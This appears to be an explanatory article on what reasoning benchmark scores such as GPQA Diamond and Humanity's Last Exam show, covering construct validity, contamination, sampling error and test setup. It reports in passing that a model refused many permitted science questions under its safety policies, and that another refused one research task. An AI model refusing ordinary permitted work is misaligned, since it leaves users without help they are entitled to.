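# What a reasoning benchmark score shows about an AI system's capability, general intelligence and real-world reliability

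## What reasoning benchmarks test and what is claimed from their scores

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same problems to many AI systems and compare their scores. Reasoning benchmarks use problems meant to require some working out as well as recall, such as competition mathematics, programming puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Researchers mostly run them on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in text. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known.

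Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers conclude from them that the model can reason, that it is intelligent in some general way, or that it will do good work in an office or a laboratory. All of these conclusions go beyond the score, some much further than others, and each needs its own support.

### Items, scoring rules and scores

Each problem in a benchmark is called an item. A scoring rule marks each reply, most simply with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the reported score is usually the percentage of items the model got right. The method is older than language models. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the core of the method as letting developers do what they like with one part of the data, the training set, and then having them compete for rank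 on another part, the test set.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark more fully, as test data, a metric, and a shared view of the task or capability that the two represent. That shared view is an interpretation. Anyone can rerun the items and recompute the metric, but doing so won't establish that the items measure reasoning rather than, for example, recall of chemistry facts.

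### GPQA Diamond

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranks GPQA Diamond as the second most popular of the benchmarks that developers advertised in 2025, behind a mathematics competition. David Rein and seven colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) from multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts then tried to answer the questions, as did skilled people from outside the question's field, who could search the web.

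Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, each with four options. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models, questions were selected if the expert validators answered them correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. Chemistry makes up 47% of the subset, physics 43% and biology 10%. One physics question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart. Solving it requires knowing that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculating that uncertainty, and picking the option that exceeds it.

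Rein and colleagues designed their benchmark to help research on scalable oversight, not to measure intelligence. Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot check for themselves. For this research, they needed questions whose answers experts know but a clever outsider cannot look up.

Interpreting a score requires a baseline. Blind guessing among four options gives 25% on average, on Diamond or any other part of GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another testing firm's results page, lists 65% for PhD experts and 34% for skilled non-experts in a sentence about the 198 hardest questions. Those figures describe the wider GPQA collection and cannot be averages for Diamond, given how its questions were selected. If at most one non-expert in three answered each Diamond question correctly, the non-experts' average there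 is at most 33.3%, and keeping the questions on which experts succeeded must raise the experts' average. The more useful expert baseline for Diamond comes from 2024, when OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, and the selection did not inflate their score because nobody had used their answers to choose the questions.

In Vals AI's version of the test, the model reasons step by step and then gives its answer as one letter in a set phrase. A short program looks for the letter and ignores the reasoning. Each question changes the score by about half a percentage point, but the choice of scoring rule can change it by much more. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused many of the science questions under its safety policies. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that the score was 93.18% when Vals AI passed the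 refused questions to a second Anthropic model and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

Scores have risen quickly. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 30.6%, not far above guessing, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3%. The next large gain came with OpenAI's o1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a score of 77.3% for it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.7% in November 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' own run. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the top models now score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation.

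### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* because older tests were saturated. They gathered 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, and offered a $500,000 prize fund to attract hard questions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer, which another language model compares with the answer key.

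Early scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and it went on to human reviewers only if the models failed. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The best result on the full set in early 2025, o1's 8.0%, therefore reflects performance on questions chosen because models of that generation got them wrong, and does not mean that o1 had 8% of expert knowledge.

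The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published the paper in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and this version reports a score of 25.3% for GPT-5. It lists GPT-5 apart from the earlier models because the developer had access to the public questions before releasing GPT-5. By September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0%, according to the comparison table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The model could use tools in that run, whereas o1 could not in its own. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online digest of Anthropic's tests, the earlier Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other tools. Even if tools raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by twice as much, most of the rise from 8% would remain.

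### Comparing two benchmarks by rank correlation

A good deal of the argument about benchmarks turns on whether two of them put models in the same order. Rank correlation expresses this as a number from −1 to 1. In the common version, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, one ranks *n* models on each benchmark, takes for every model the difference *d* between its two ranks, and, if no scores tie, computes

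ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The value ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed orders. A value near 0 means the order on one benchmark does little to predict the order on the other. The table below has two groups of four models. For the older group, the GPQA Diamond scores come from Vals AI, and the Humanity's Last Exam scores, without tools, come from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. For the 2026 group, both sets of scores come from OpenAI, and the models had tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

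| Group | Model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Rank | Humanity's Last Exam (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | GPT-5 | 85.6 | 1 | 25.3 | 1 |
| 2024–25 | o1 | 73.2 | 2 | 8.0 | 2 |
| 2024–25 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3 | 3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 2024–25 | GPT-4o | 53.8 | 4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 1 | 57.2 | 4 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 1 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 2.5 | 63.6 | 3 |
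| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 4 | 63.8 | 2 |

In the older group every *d* is zero, so ρ = 1. If o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had swapped places on one benchmark, Σ*d*² would be 2 and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In the 2026 group two models tie on GPQA Diamond, so both get rank 2.5. The short formula does not account for ties, but the ordinary correlation coefficient of the two columns of ranks does, and it is about −0.63.

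The two benchmarks rank the four older models in the same order but the four newer ones in very different orders. On GPQA Diamond, the older models' scores span 32 points, while the newer models' scores span only 3.4 points, or about seven questions. A rank correlation ignores the size of these gaps, so a difference of two or three questions counts as much as a difference of fifty. Four models are too few to judge either benchmark, but a rank correlation always depends on which models are included.

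### Five claims from one score

From a score such as 96% on GPQA Diamond, a reader might conclude any of the following:

1. The model answers these items correctly.
2. It can solve this kind of problem.
3. It has the capability that people name when they describe the benchmark, such as reasoning.
4. It is generally intelligent.
5. It will be useful and reliable in practice.

These claims are ordered roughly by how far they are from what the test measures. A later claim can be true without an earlier one, since a spam filter can be useful and reliable without any general intelligence. Usefulness comes last because it concerns what happens in workplaces, where nobody has written the problems down in advance.

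Model announcements tend to mix these claims. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 opened with the statement that the model "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. Taken literally, this is a claim about the test items, and it is true, since o1 scored higher than the recruited experts on the same questions. But "PhD-level" can be read more broadly, and OpenAI cautioned later in the announcement that the results did not imply o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was more proficient at some of the problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

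The word "some" in that caveat matters because o1's accuracy varied widely by subject. It scored 92.8% on the physics questions, 69.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry. The overall 77.3% is the average of those scores weighted by Diamond's mix of subjects, and on a test made only of its chemistry questions, the same model would have scored nearly 13 points lower. Even the modest claim that a model can solve "this kind of problem" therefore depends on how broadly the kind is defined.

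Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on their exam, Humanity's Last Exam, would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers and a command of advanced scientific knowledge. It would not on its own suggest that a model could do research autonomously. Their preprint called the exam the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, but the version published in *Nature* a year later dropped the word "final".

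Claims about a named capability are bolder, and they are common. OpenAI wrote that its training process "dramatically improves the model's ability to reason". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models improved in areas like coding, reasoning and vision. A benchmark score can support such a claim only if we know which capability the benchmark measures. Developers disagree with one another about this and are inconsistent in their own accounts of it.

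Baack and colleagues examined the announcements of 139 model releases by eleven developers in 2025, which together highlighted 231 benchmarks, and compared the developers' labels with what each benchmark was designed to measure. They found inconsistencies across all the benchmarks in their data. For example, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its paper presents it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of release announcements did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have labelled it "Reasoning", xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under instructions, "post-training" and "text".

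Some of this variation in labels is harmless, since a programming puzzle may well take reasoning and both labels can be right. The study also leaves out model cards, the separate documents in which developers may describe a test more carefully. But whichever label is correct, if developers can present the same percentage as coding in March and as reasoning in June, the percentage alone doesn't establish which capability the model has. Baack and colleagues also found that the papers introducing the five most popular tests of general knowledge, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. They go further and conclude that highlighted benchmarks work mainly as flexible narrative devices that help to position a product. That is an inference about motive, and the labels would look much the same if the field only lacked an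 agreed vocabulary.

OpenAI has used the language of intelligence to describe both a benchmark and a model. In 2024 it called GPQA Diamond "a difficult intelligence benchmark", although Rein and colleagues created it for a quite different purpose. Two years later it introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and The Next Web (2026) reported that a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, had drawn most of the attention at the launch. Benchmark authors differ on how their tests relate to AGI. MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of academic subjects, are intended to help measure progress towards "Expert AGI", a level at which a system matches the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would not by itself be evidence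 of AGI.

OpenAI said that Astra handles "the most demanding professional work" and that users can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence in its judgment. It supported this with tests of computer use and office work and with customer testimonials, rather than with GPQA Diamond, which by then it listed under the heading "Academic". Anthropic likewise pointed to finished projects such as large software migrations and three working electronic devices. So it is often readers, seeing both kinds of result on one page, who infer workplace ability from a score on a science quiz. In 2024, OpenAI found evidence against making that inference too quickly. People who compared replies from a preview version of o1 with replies from GPT-4o preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks, even though o1-preview had scored far higher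 on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI concluded that the model was not well suited to every use.

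## The steps from a score to a claim about capability

Psychologists have long faced the problem of inferring an ability from a test score. They cannot observe traits such as intelligence or extroversion directly, so they infer them from test results. They call such a trait a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that trait. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues illustrate the idea with the puzzle games on LinkedIn, which tell quick players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The recorded times may be accurate, but racing someone at sudoku is a poor way to find out who is smarter, so the puzzle has low construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

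An AI system's score on GPQA Diamond can be accurate even if a claim about reasoning based on it is false. The evidence needed to support that claim depends on what makes a test valid, which psychologists disagree about.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts and asks which of them suits language models.

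Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the oldest of the three in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a network of law-like relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. On this view, reasoning is whatever shows up in solving syllogisms and continuing number sequences, correlates with working memory, and has little to do with emotional intelligence. Researchers validate a reasoning test by checking whether its scores fit those relations.

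Freiesleben suggests that the makers of a reasoning benchmark start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general ability at the top. They would build a separate benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, check that independently made benchmarks of the same task agree, and combine the results in a weighted average. Then they would run many models and check whether the average rises with working memory scores (convergent validity) and is unrelated to emotional intelligence scores (discriminant validity). By this standard, a set of science questions could be at most one part of a reasoning benchmark.

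Denny Borsboom's 2004 account of validity is simpler and stricter. A test is valid only if the construct it measures exists and differences in that construct cause the differences in scores, much as temperature exists and makes the mercury in a thermometer rise. Validating a reasoning benchmark would therefore require identifying what a model's reasoning ability consists of and showing that it causes scores to rise and fall. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. Freiesleben considers this far short of a mechanism for reasoning.

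A follower of Borsboom could accept that and conclude that nobody should yet claim to measure a model's capabilities. Freiesleben finds that conclusion too restrictive, because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. This reply works only if the predictions are accurate, and much of the dispute is about whether they are.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that researchers validate an interpretation or use of test scores, rather than the test itself. A GPQA Diamond score might be good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions but poor evidence that a laboratory should let it plan experiments. On this view, anyone who calls the benchmark valid would have to say what it is valid for. To make a claim from the score, they would also have to state the claim, list the assumptions that connect it to the score,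 and give evidence for each assumption.

### The case for a network and the case for an argument

Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's account because it lets researchers study reasoning in language models without first settling whether a model can reason. It also gives "reasoning" a definite meaning, which Messick and Kane largely leave to others. Critics of Messick and Kane add that their version of validity covers so much, including the ethical consequences of using a test, that it is hard to say when anyone has established it. Cronbach and Meehl's account is also easier to apply to models than to people, because running another benchmark on the same model is easy, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

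Borsboom doubted that a network could single out any psychological construct, and wrote that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben concedes that a good fit between network and scores does not prove that reasoning causes the scores. But if it does, the expected correlations should appear, so their absence would count against the benchmark or the theory. It can be difficult to tell which is at fault, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark designers have only begun to adopt rigorous methods of validation.

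A more awkward problem is that the proposed network comes from research on people. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning tests and badly on tests of working memory, which we would not expect from the human theory. Freiesleben defends using a human network because people understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense, so the network keeps the technical meaning close to the one readers will assume. This is a good reason to test whether the relations found in people also hold in models, but it isn't evidence that they do. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may turn out to be different.

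Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make the case for the argument-based account of Messick and Kane. They put its core in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured scores M(F) of a set of models F, together with additional assumptions A, must imply the inference I that someone wants to draw. Researchers state the inference, list the conditions under which it holds, collect evidence for and against each, and then limit the claim to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of such an argument to a bridge with several spans. The whole argument can fail if one part does, so researchers should examine the weakest part most closely.

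They try the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Computer-vision researchers long treated scores on it as a measure of progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the collection by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order. This evidence undermines the claim that an ImageNet error rate holds for image recognition in general, but it supports the smaller claim that a model which does better on ImageNet tends to do better on other sets of images. A single verdict of "valid" or "invalid" on ImageNet would not have separated these two claims.

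The two positions come from papers that share an author, and they are closer than they look. Freiesleben and Zezulka say, as Kane did, that a claim about a capability such as reasoning needs a theory of that capability in addition to the other conditions. A network could supply that theory. But the argument-based account is more convenient for examining a single claim about a single score, because one can start before anyone has agreed on a theory of machine reasoning.

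### From 95% on GPQA Diamond to "reasons like a scientist"

Suppose someone says that a model reasons like a scientist because it scores 95% on GPQA Diamond. Kane's scheme divides this inference into four steps, each with its own premise.

| Step | Conclusion | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model answered about 188 of the 198 questions correctly | The answer key is right, and the marking rule gives credit where it is due |
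| Generalisation | It would answer about 95% of similar questions correctly | The questions are a large and fair sample of their kind, and the model was not fitted to them |
| Extrapolation | It reasons like a scientist | Success on the questions depends on the abilities that scientists use when they reason |
| Use | A laboratory should rely on it, for instance to choose experiments | Relying on it gives better results than the alternatives |

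The scoring step is fairly reliable. Expert validators arrived at the listed answers independently, which is evidence that the key is mostly right, and a program can hardly misgrade a single letter. Luck also explains little of the result. If the model knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.95, which gives *k* = 0.933, so guessing would have added fewer than two percentage points.

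The main objection is that the program marks only the letter the model chose. A model could eliminate implausible options without being able to solve the problem, or make two errors that cancel out, and still get full credit. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that multiple-choice tests can reward such tricks, and that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as the answer. The objection doesn't affect the claim that the model picked the right options, only the further claim that each right option came from good reasoning.

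Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for generalisation: the test data are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. The 198 questions here are enough. If they were a random sample, the standard error for a score of 95% would be √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 92% to 98%.

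However, experts wrote the questions for the benchmark, and the selection favoured those that experts tend to answer correctly and outsiders don't, so they are not a random sample. At most, the 95% applies to further questions produced by the same procedure in the same mix of subjects, not to graduate-level science questions in general.

Independence is the bigger worry because the questions, or close copies of them, may have been in the model's training data. A direct check is to write new questions by the same procedure and see whether the score holds. Researchers have done something like this for GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, and found significant drops, which Bean and colleagues think probably came from contamination. Scores on the rebuilt ImageNet also fell, but the team that rebuilt it attributed the drop to subtle differences between the old and new photographs.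 A drop alone therefore doesn't show which cause is responsible, but either would be a reason to expect a score below 95% on the next set.

Extrapolation is the weakest step. It holds only if answering GPQA questions takes reasoning, and that reasoning is the kind scientists do.

Developers often present GPQA as a reasoning benchmark, and the way Rein and colleagues made it suggests an objection. The skilled outsiders who failed on the questions could presumably reason about as well as the experts, but they lacked training in the subject. On this view, a high score shows specialist knowledge, and the label "reasoning" is wrong.

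The objection has force, but it proves less than it seems to. The outsiders could look up facts, so the questions evidently require something that is hard to find by searching. Experts have also learned how to work in their field, such as which approximation to make or which reaction to suspect, and whether to call that knowledge or reasoning is partly a matter of definition. The question about the two quantum states, for example, requires knowing a piece of physics and calculating with it. Model scores also provide some evidence that reasoning matters. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its steps, scored far higher than GPT-4o. If the two models knew about the same amount of science, working through the steps must have made the difference, but people outside OpenAI can't easily check whether the models' knowledge was similar.

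Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark requires knowledge it isn't meant to measure, researchers test for that knowledge directly and adjust the score, so that ignorance of a fact doesn't count as a failure to reason. For GPQA, researchers could supply the relevant facts with each question and measure how much accuracy rises. This would be more informative for weaker models, since a model that scores 95% makes only ten errors.

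Even if every question tested reasoning, GPQA would cover only a small part of what scientists use reasoning for. They also decide what to study, design experiments, and notice when a result makes no sense. Psychologists call this shortfall construct underrepresentation. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the company Gamow Labs, tests one of the missing parts. It turns 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects into tasks. An AI agent receives the records that existed at the time and must commit to the next step. The researchers grade its choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria taken from what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

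The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, so the difficulty was in applying it. There are only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task once, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only sensible one. The 96% and 41% scores also come from quite different marking schemes, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Still, LabBench tests something closer to a scientist's reasoning than GPQA does, and the results count against the claim. There is much better support for the narrower claim that the model answers closed questions in physics, chemistry and biology more accurately than the PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited.

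The last step, use, needs evidence from the setting where people will use the model. Freiesleben gives the example of choosing a model to fill in tax forms by its reasoning score. This would require evidence that the score correlates with skill at filling in tax forms, which is a question of criterion validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, add that a rule for acting on scores should reflect the real benefits and drawbacks, be fair to different groups and have no harmful side effects. GPQA counts every wrong answer the same, but in a laboratory one bad suggestion may waste an afternoon and another may ruin a year's samples. Side effects are also a concern because, according to Bean and colleagues, once many developers compete on a benchmark, they come to favour techniques that suit that benchmark in particular.

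Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a use of it. A use can also be sensible when a more ambitious interpretation fails. For example, a laboratory might benefit from asking a model for suggestions and having its staff check them, even if the model does not reason like a scientist.

### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

The GPQA example involves many premises. Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed whether benchmark makers usually supply evidence for theirs. They started with 46,114 papers presented between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially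 changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. Across all subjects, 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about 22% of the papers had no definition, 37% had a contested one, and roughly 41% had one that most researchers would accept.

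Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues accepted weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. To compare models, 16.0% gave estimates of uncertainty or ran statistical tests. In the other 84%, readers could not tell from the paper whether a small lead was more than chance.

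These figures are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published elsewhere, such as Humanity's Last Exam. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from the score then has to supply that evidence.

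Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K in detail and conclude that it is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They found that its makers had said what they were measuring, written new problems, explained how large the set was and reported variation over repeated runs. The makers had also given their model a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. Bean and colleagues are doubtful when people extend the result from mathematics problems to logical reasoning, a step that is also a problem for the GPQA claim.

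### Two tests of research taste

A clear definition can still differ from the one a reader has in mind. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word, from a systematised concept, which is one explicit version of it. The test and its measurements come after the systematised concept, but they argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the test. When a concept has several versions, a test may be valid for only some of them.

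In 2026 this happened with "research taste", a common term for good judgment about what research to do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark fixes the problem in advance and measures only experiment design and interpretation. It has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The model under test then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

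Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits with the same coding model, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They express taste as a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a given score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. Claude Fable 5.1 achieved 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval starts at 0.76, and a multiplier of 1 would only match the experts, so it may not have beaten them.

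*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers called strongly confident and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The model must say which proposal the researchers preferred in each of the 92 remaining pairs.

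Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models on general tests of agents, scored near the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is clearer.

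The results of both studies can be right, even though a headline about either could say that AI has research taste or that it lacks it. The tests set different tasks and define success differently. In TasteVal, a model tries something, sees the result and tries again, and its final product gets a score that does not depend on anyone's opinion. In TASTE, a model reads two plans that nobody has carried out, and the standard is what experts prefer. Expert opinion is a shaky standard in this field, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. TasteVal avoids that problem, but Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research does not offer.

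*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a third standard, which is what researchers went on to publish. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers from 2026. The models' ideas matched the later papers at about 18% of the rate at which those papers matched one another. Matching later papers is a questionable sign of taste, since a brilliant proposal might match none of them. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing where they came from, and the ones that matched no human paper did worst. The six models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may understate what the strongest models can do.

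In political science, the split appeared within a single benchmark. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. The tests also suggest that choosing experiments involves more than one ability. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at it on TasteVal, where it could learn from each result before designing the next experiment, but met about two in five criteria on LabBench, where it had to commit to a single step in a biology project.

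## What must be known about a score before it can be read

Suppose one model scores 95% on GPQA Diamond and another scores 93%. The first may have more scientific knowledge. But the gap may also exist because its developer gave it more computing time per question, because some of the questions were in its training data, or by chance. The percentages would be the same in each case, so a reader needs more information even to conclude that the first model is better at the test.

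### Sampling error

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a different set of equally hard questions would give a somewhat different score. At a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is about 1.5 points, or three questions, and a one-point lead is a difference of two questions.

The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a lead would have to exceed about 4.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Leads at the top of GPQA Diamond are much smaller. On Vals AI's final leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.20% and Grok 4.6 94.70%, so about one and a half questions separate first place from third.

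The errors are not independent, though, because both models answer the same questions. An item-by-item comparison takes advantage of this by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't help determine which model is better.

For example, suppose model A answers 191 questions correctly and model B answers 185. Their scores are 96.5% and 93.4%, and the three-point lead falls short of the threshold. If B missed every question A missed and six more, then exactly one model was right on six questions, and it was A each time. Two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided only about 3% of the time, as often as six coin tosses all land the same way up. If the models had no errors in common, exactly one was right on 20 questions, and A answered 13 of those correctly. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven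 about 26% of the time. The evidence for A is much stronger in the first case, but a reader who has only the percentages can't tell the two cases apart.

Repeating a test removes only some of the chance variation in a score. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results. Averaging reduces the effect of this randomness, but the score still depends on only 198 questions. Epoch AI reports standard errors mostly between two and three points.

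### Prompts, tools and providers

In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI measured 55%, with a standard error of three points. The ten-point gap is about twenty questions, too many to be due to chance. Epoch thought different settings caused the gap but could not identify them, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

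Epoch later compared published scores with its own for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and found much closer agreement. For GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch found no statistically significant difference for any of the eight. The ten-point gap of 2024 therefore looks like an exception. However, the errors were two or three points, so the comparison could hardly have detected a developer that inflated its score by one or two. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves, and six of those seven were slightly higher than Epoch's, which is weak evidence of inflation at most.

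Small changes in prompt wording affect scores less than they used to. Standard testing programs give models different instructions for GPQA Diamond, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied both for OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with a single set-up varied about as much. Some older models were more sensitive to the instructions. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required form and got no credit. Such a score mostly reflects how well the model follows formatting instructions.

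The set-up matters more when a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools. The software that runs the agent, called a scaffold, determines which tools it has and how it may use them. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in published software, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers also don't always use the same questions. OpenAI tested its o3 model on 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with the computing environment, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484.

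Developers can also raise a score by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it answer several times and taking the most common answer. If they count a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, a model with a 30% chance of solving it on each attempt has an 83% chance of getting credit for it in five independent attempts.

OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini included two scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. One was 10% or less and the other was at least 25%. Epoch's own test gave 11%. In a comment reproduced in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone involved in that test guessed that the higher score came from some mixture of extra computing, tools, scaffolding and voting among several answers. Both scores may be accurate, but anyone who expected the higher one from the product on sale would have been disappointed.

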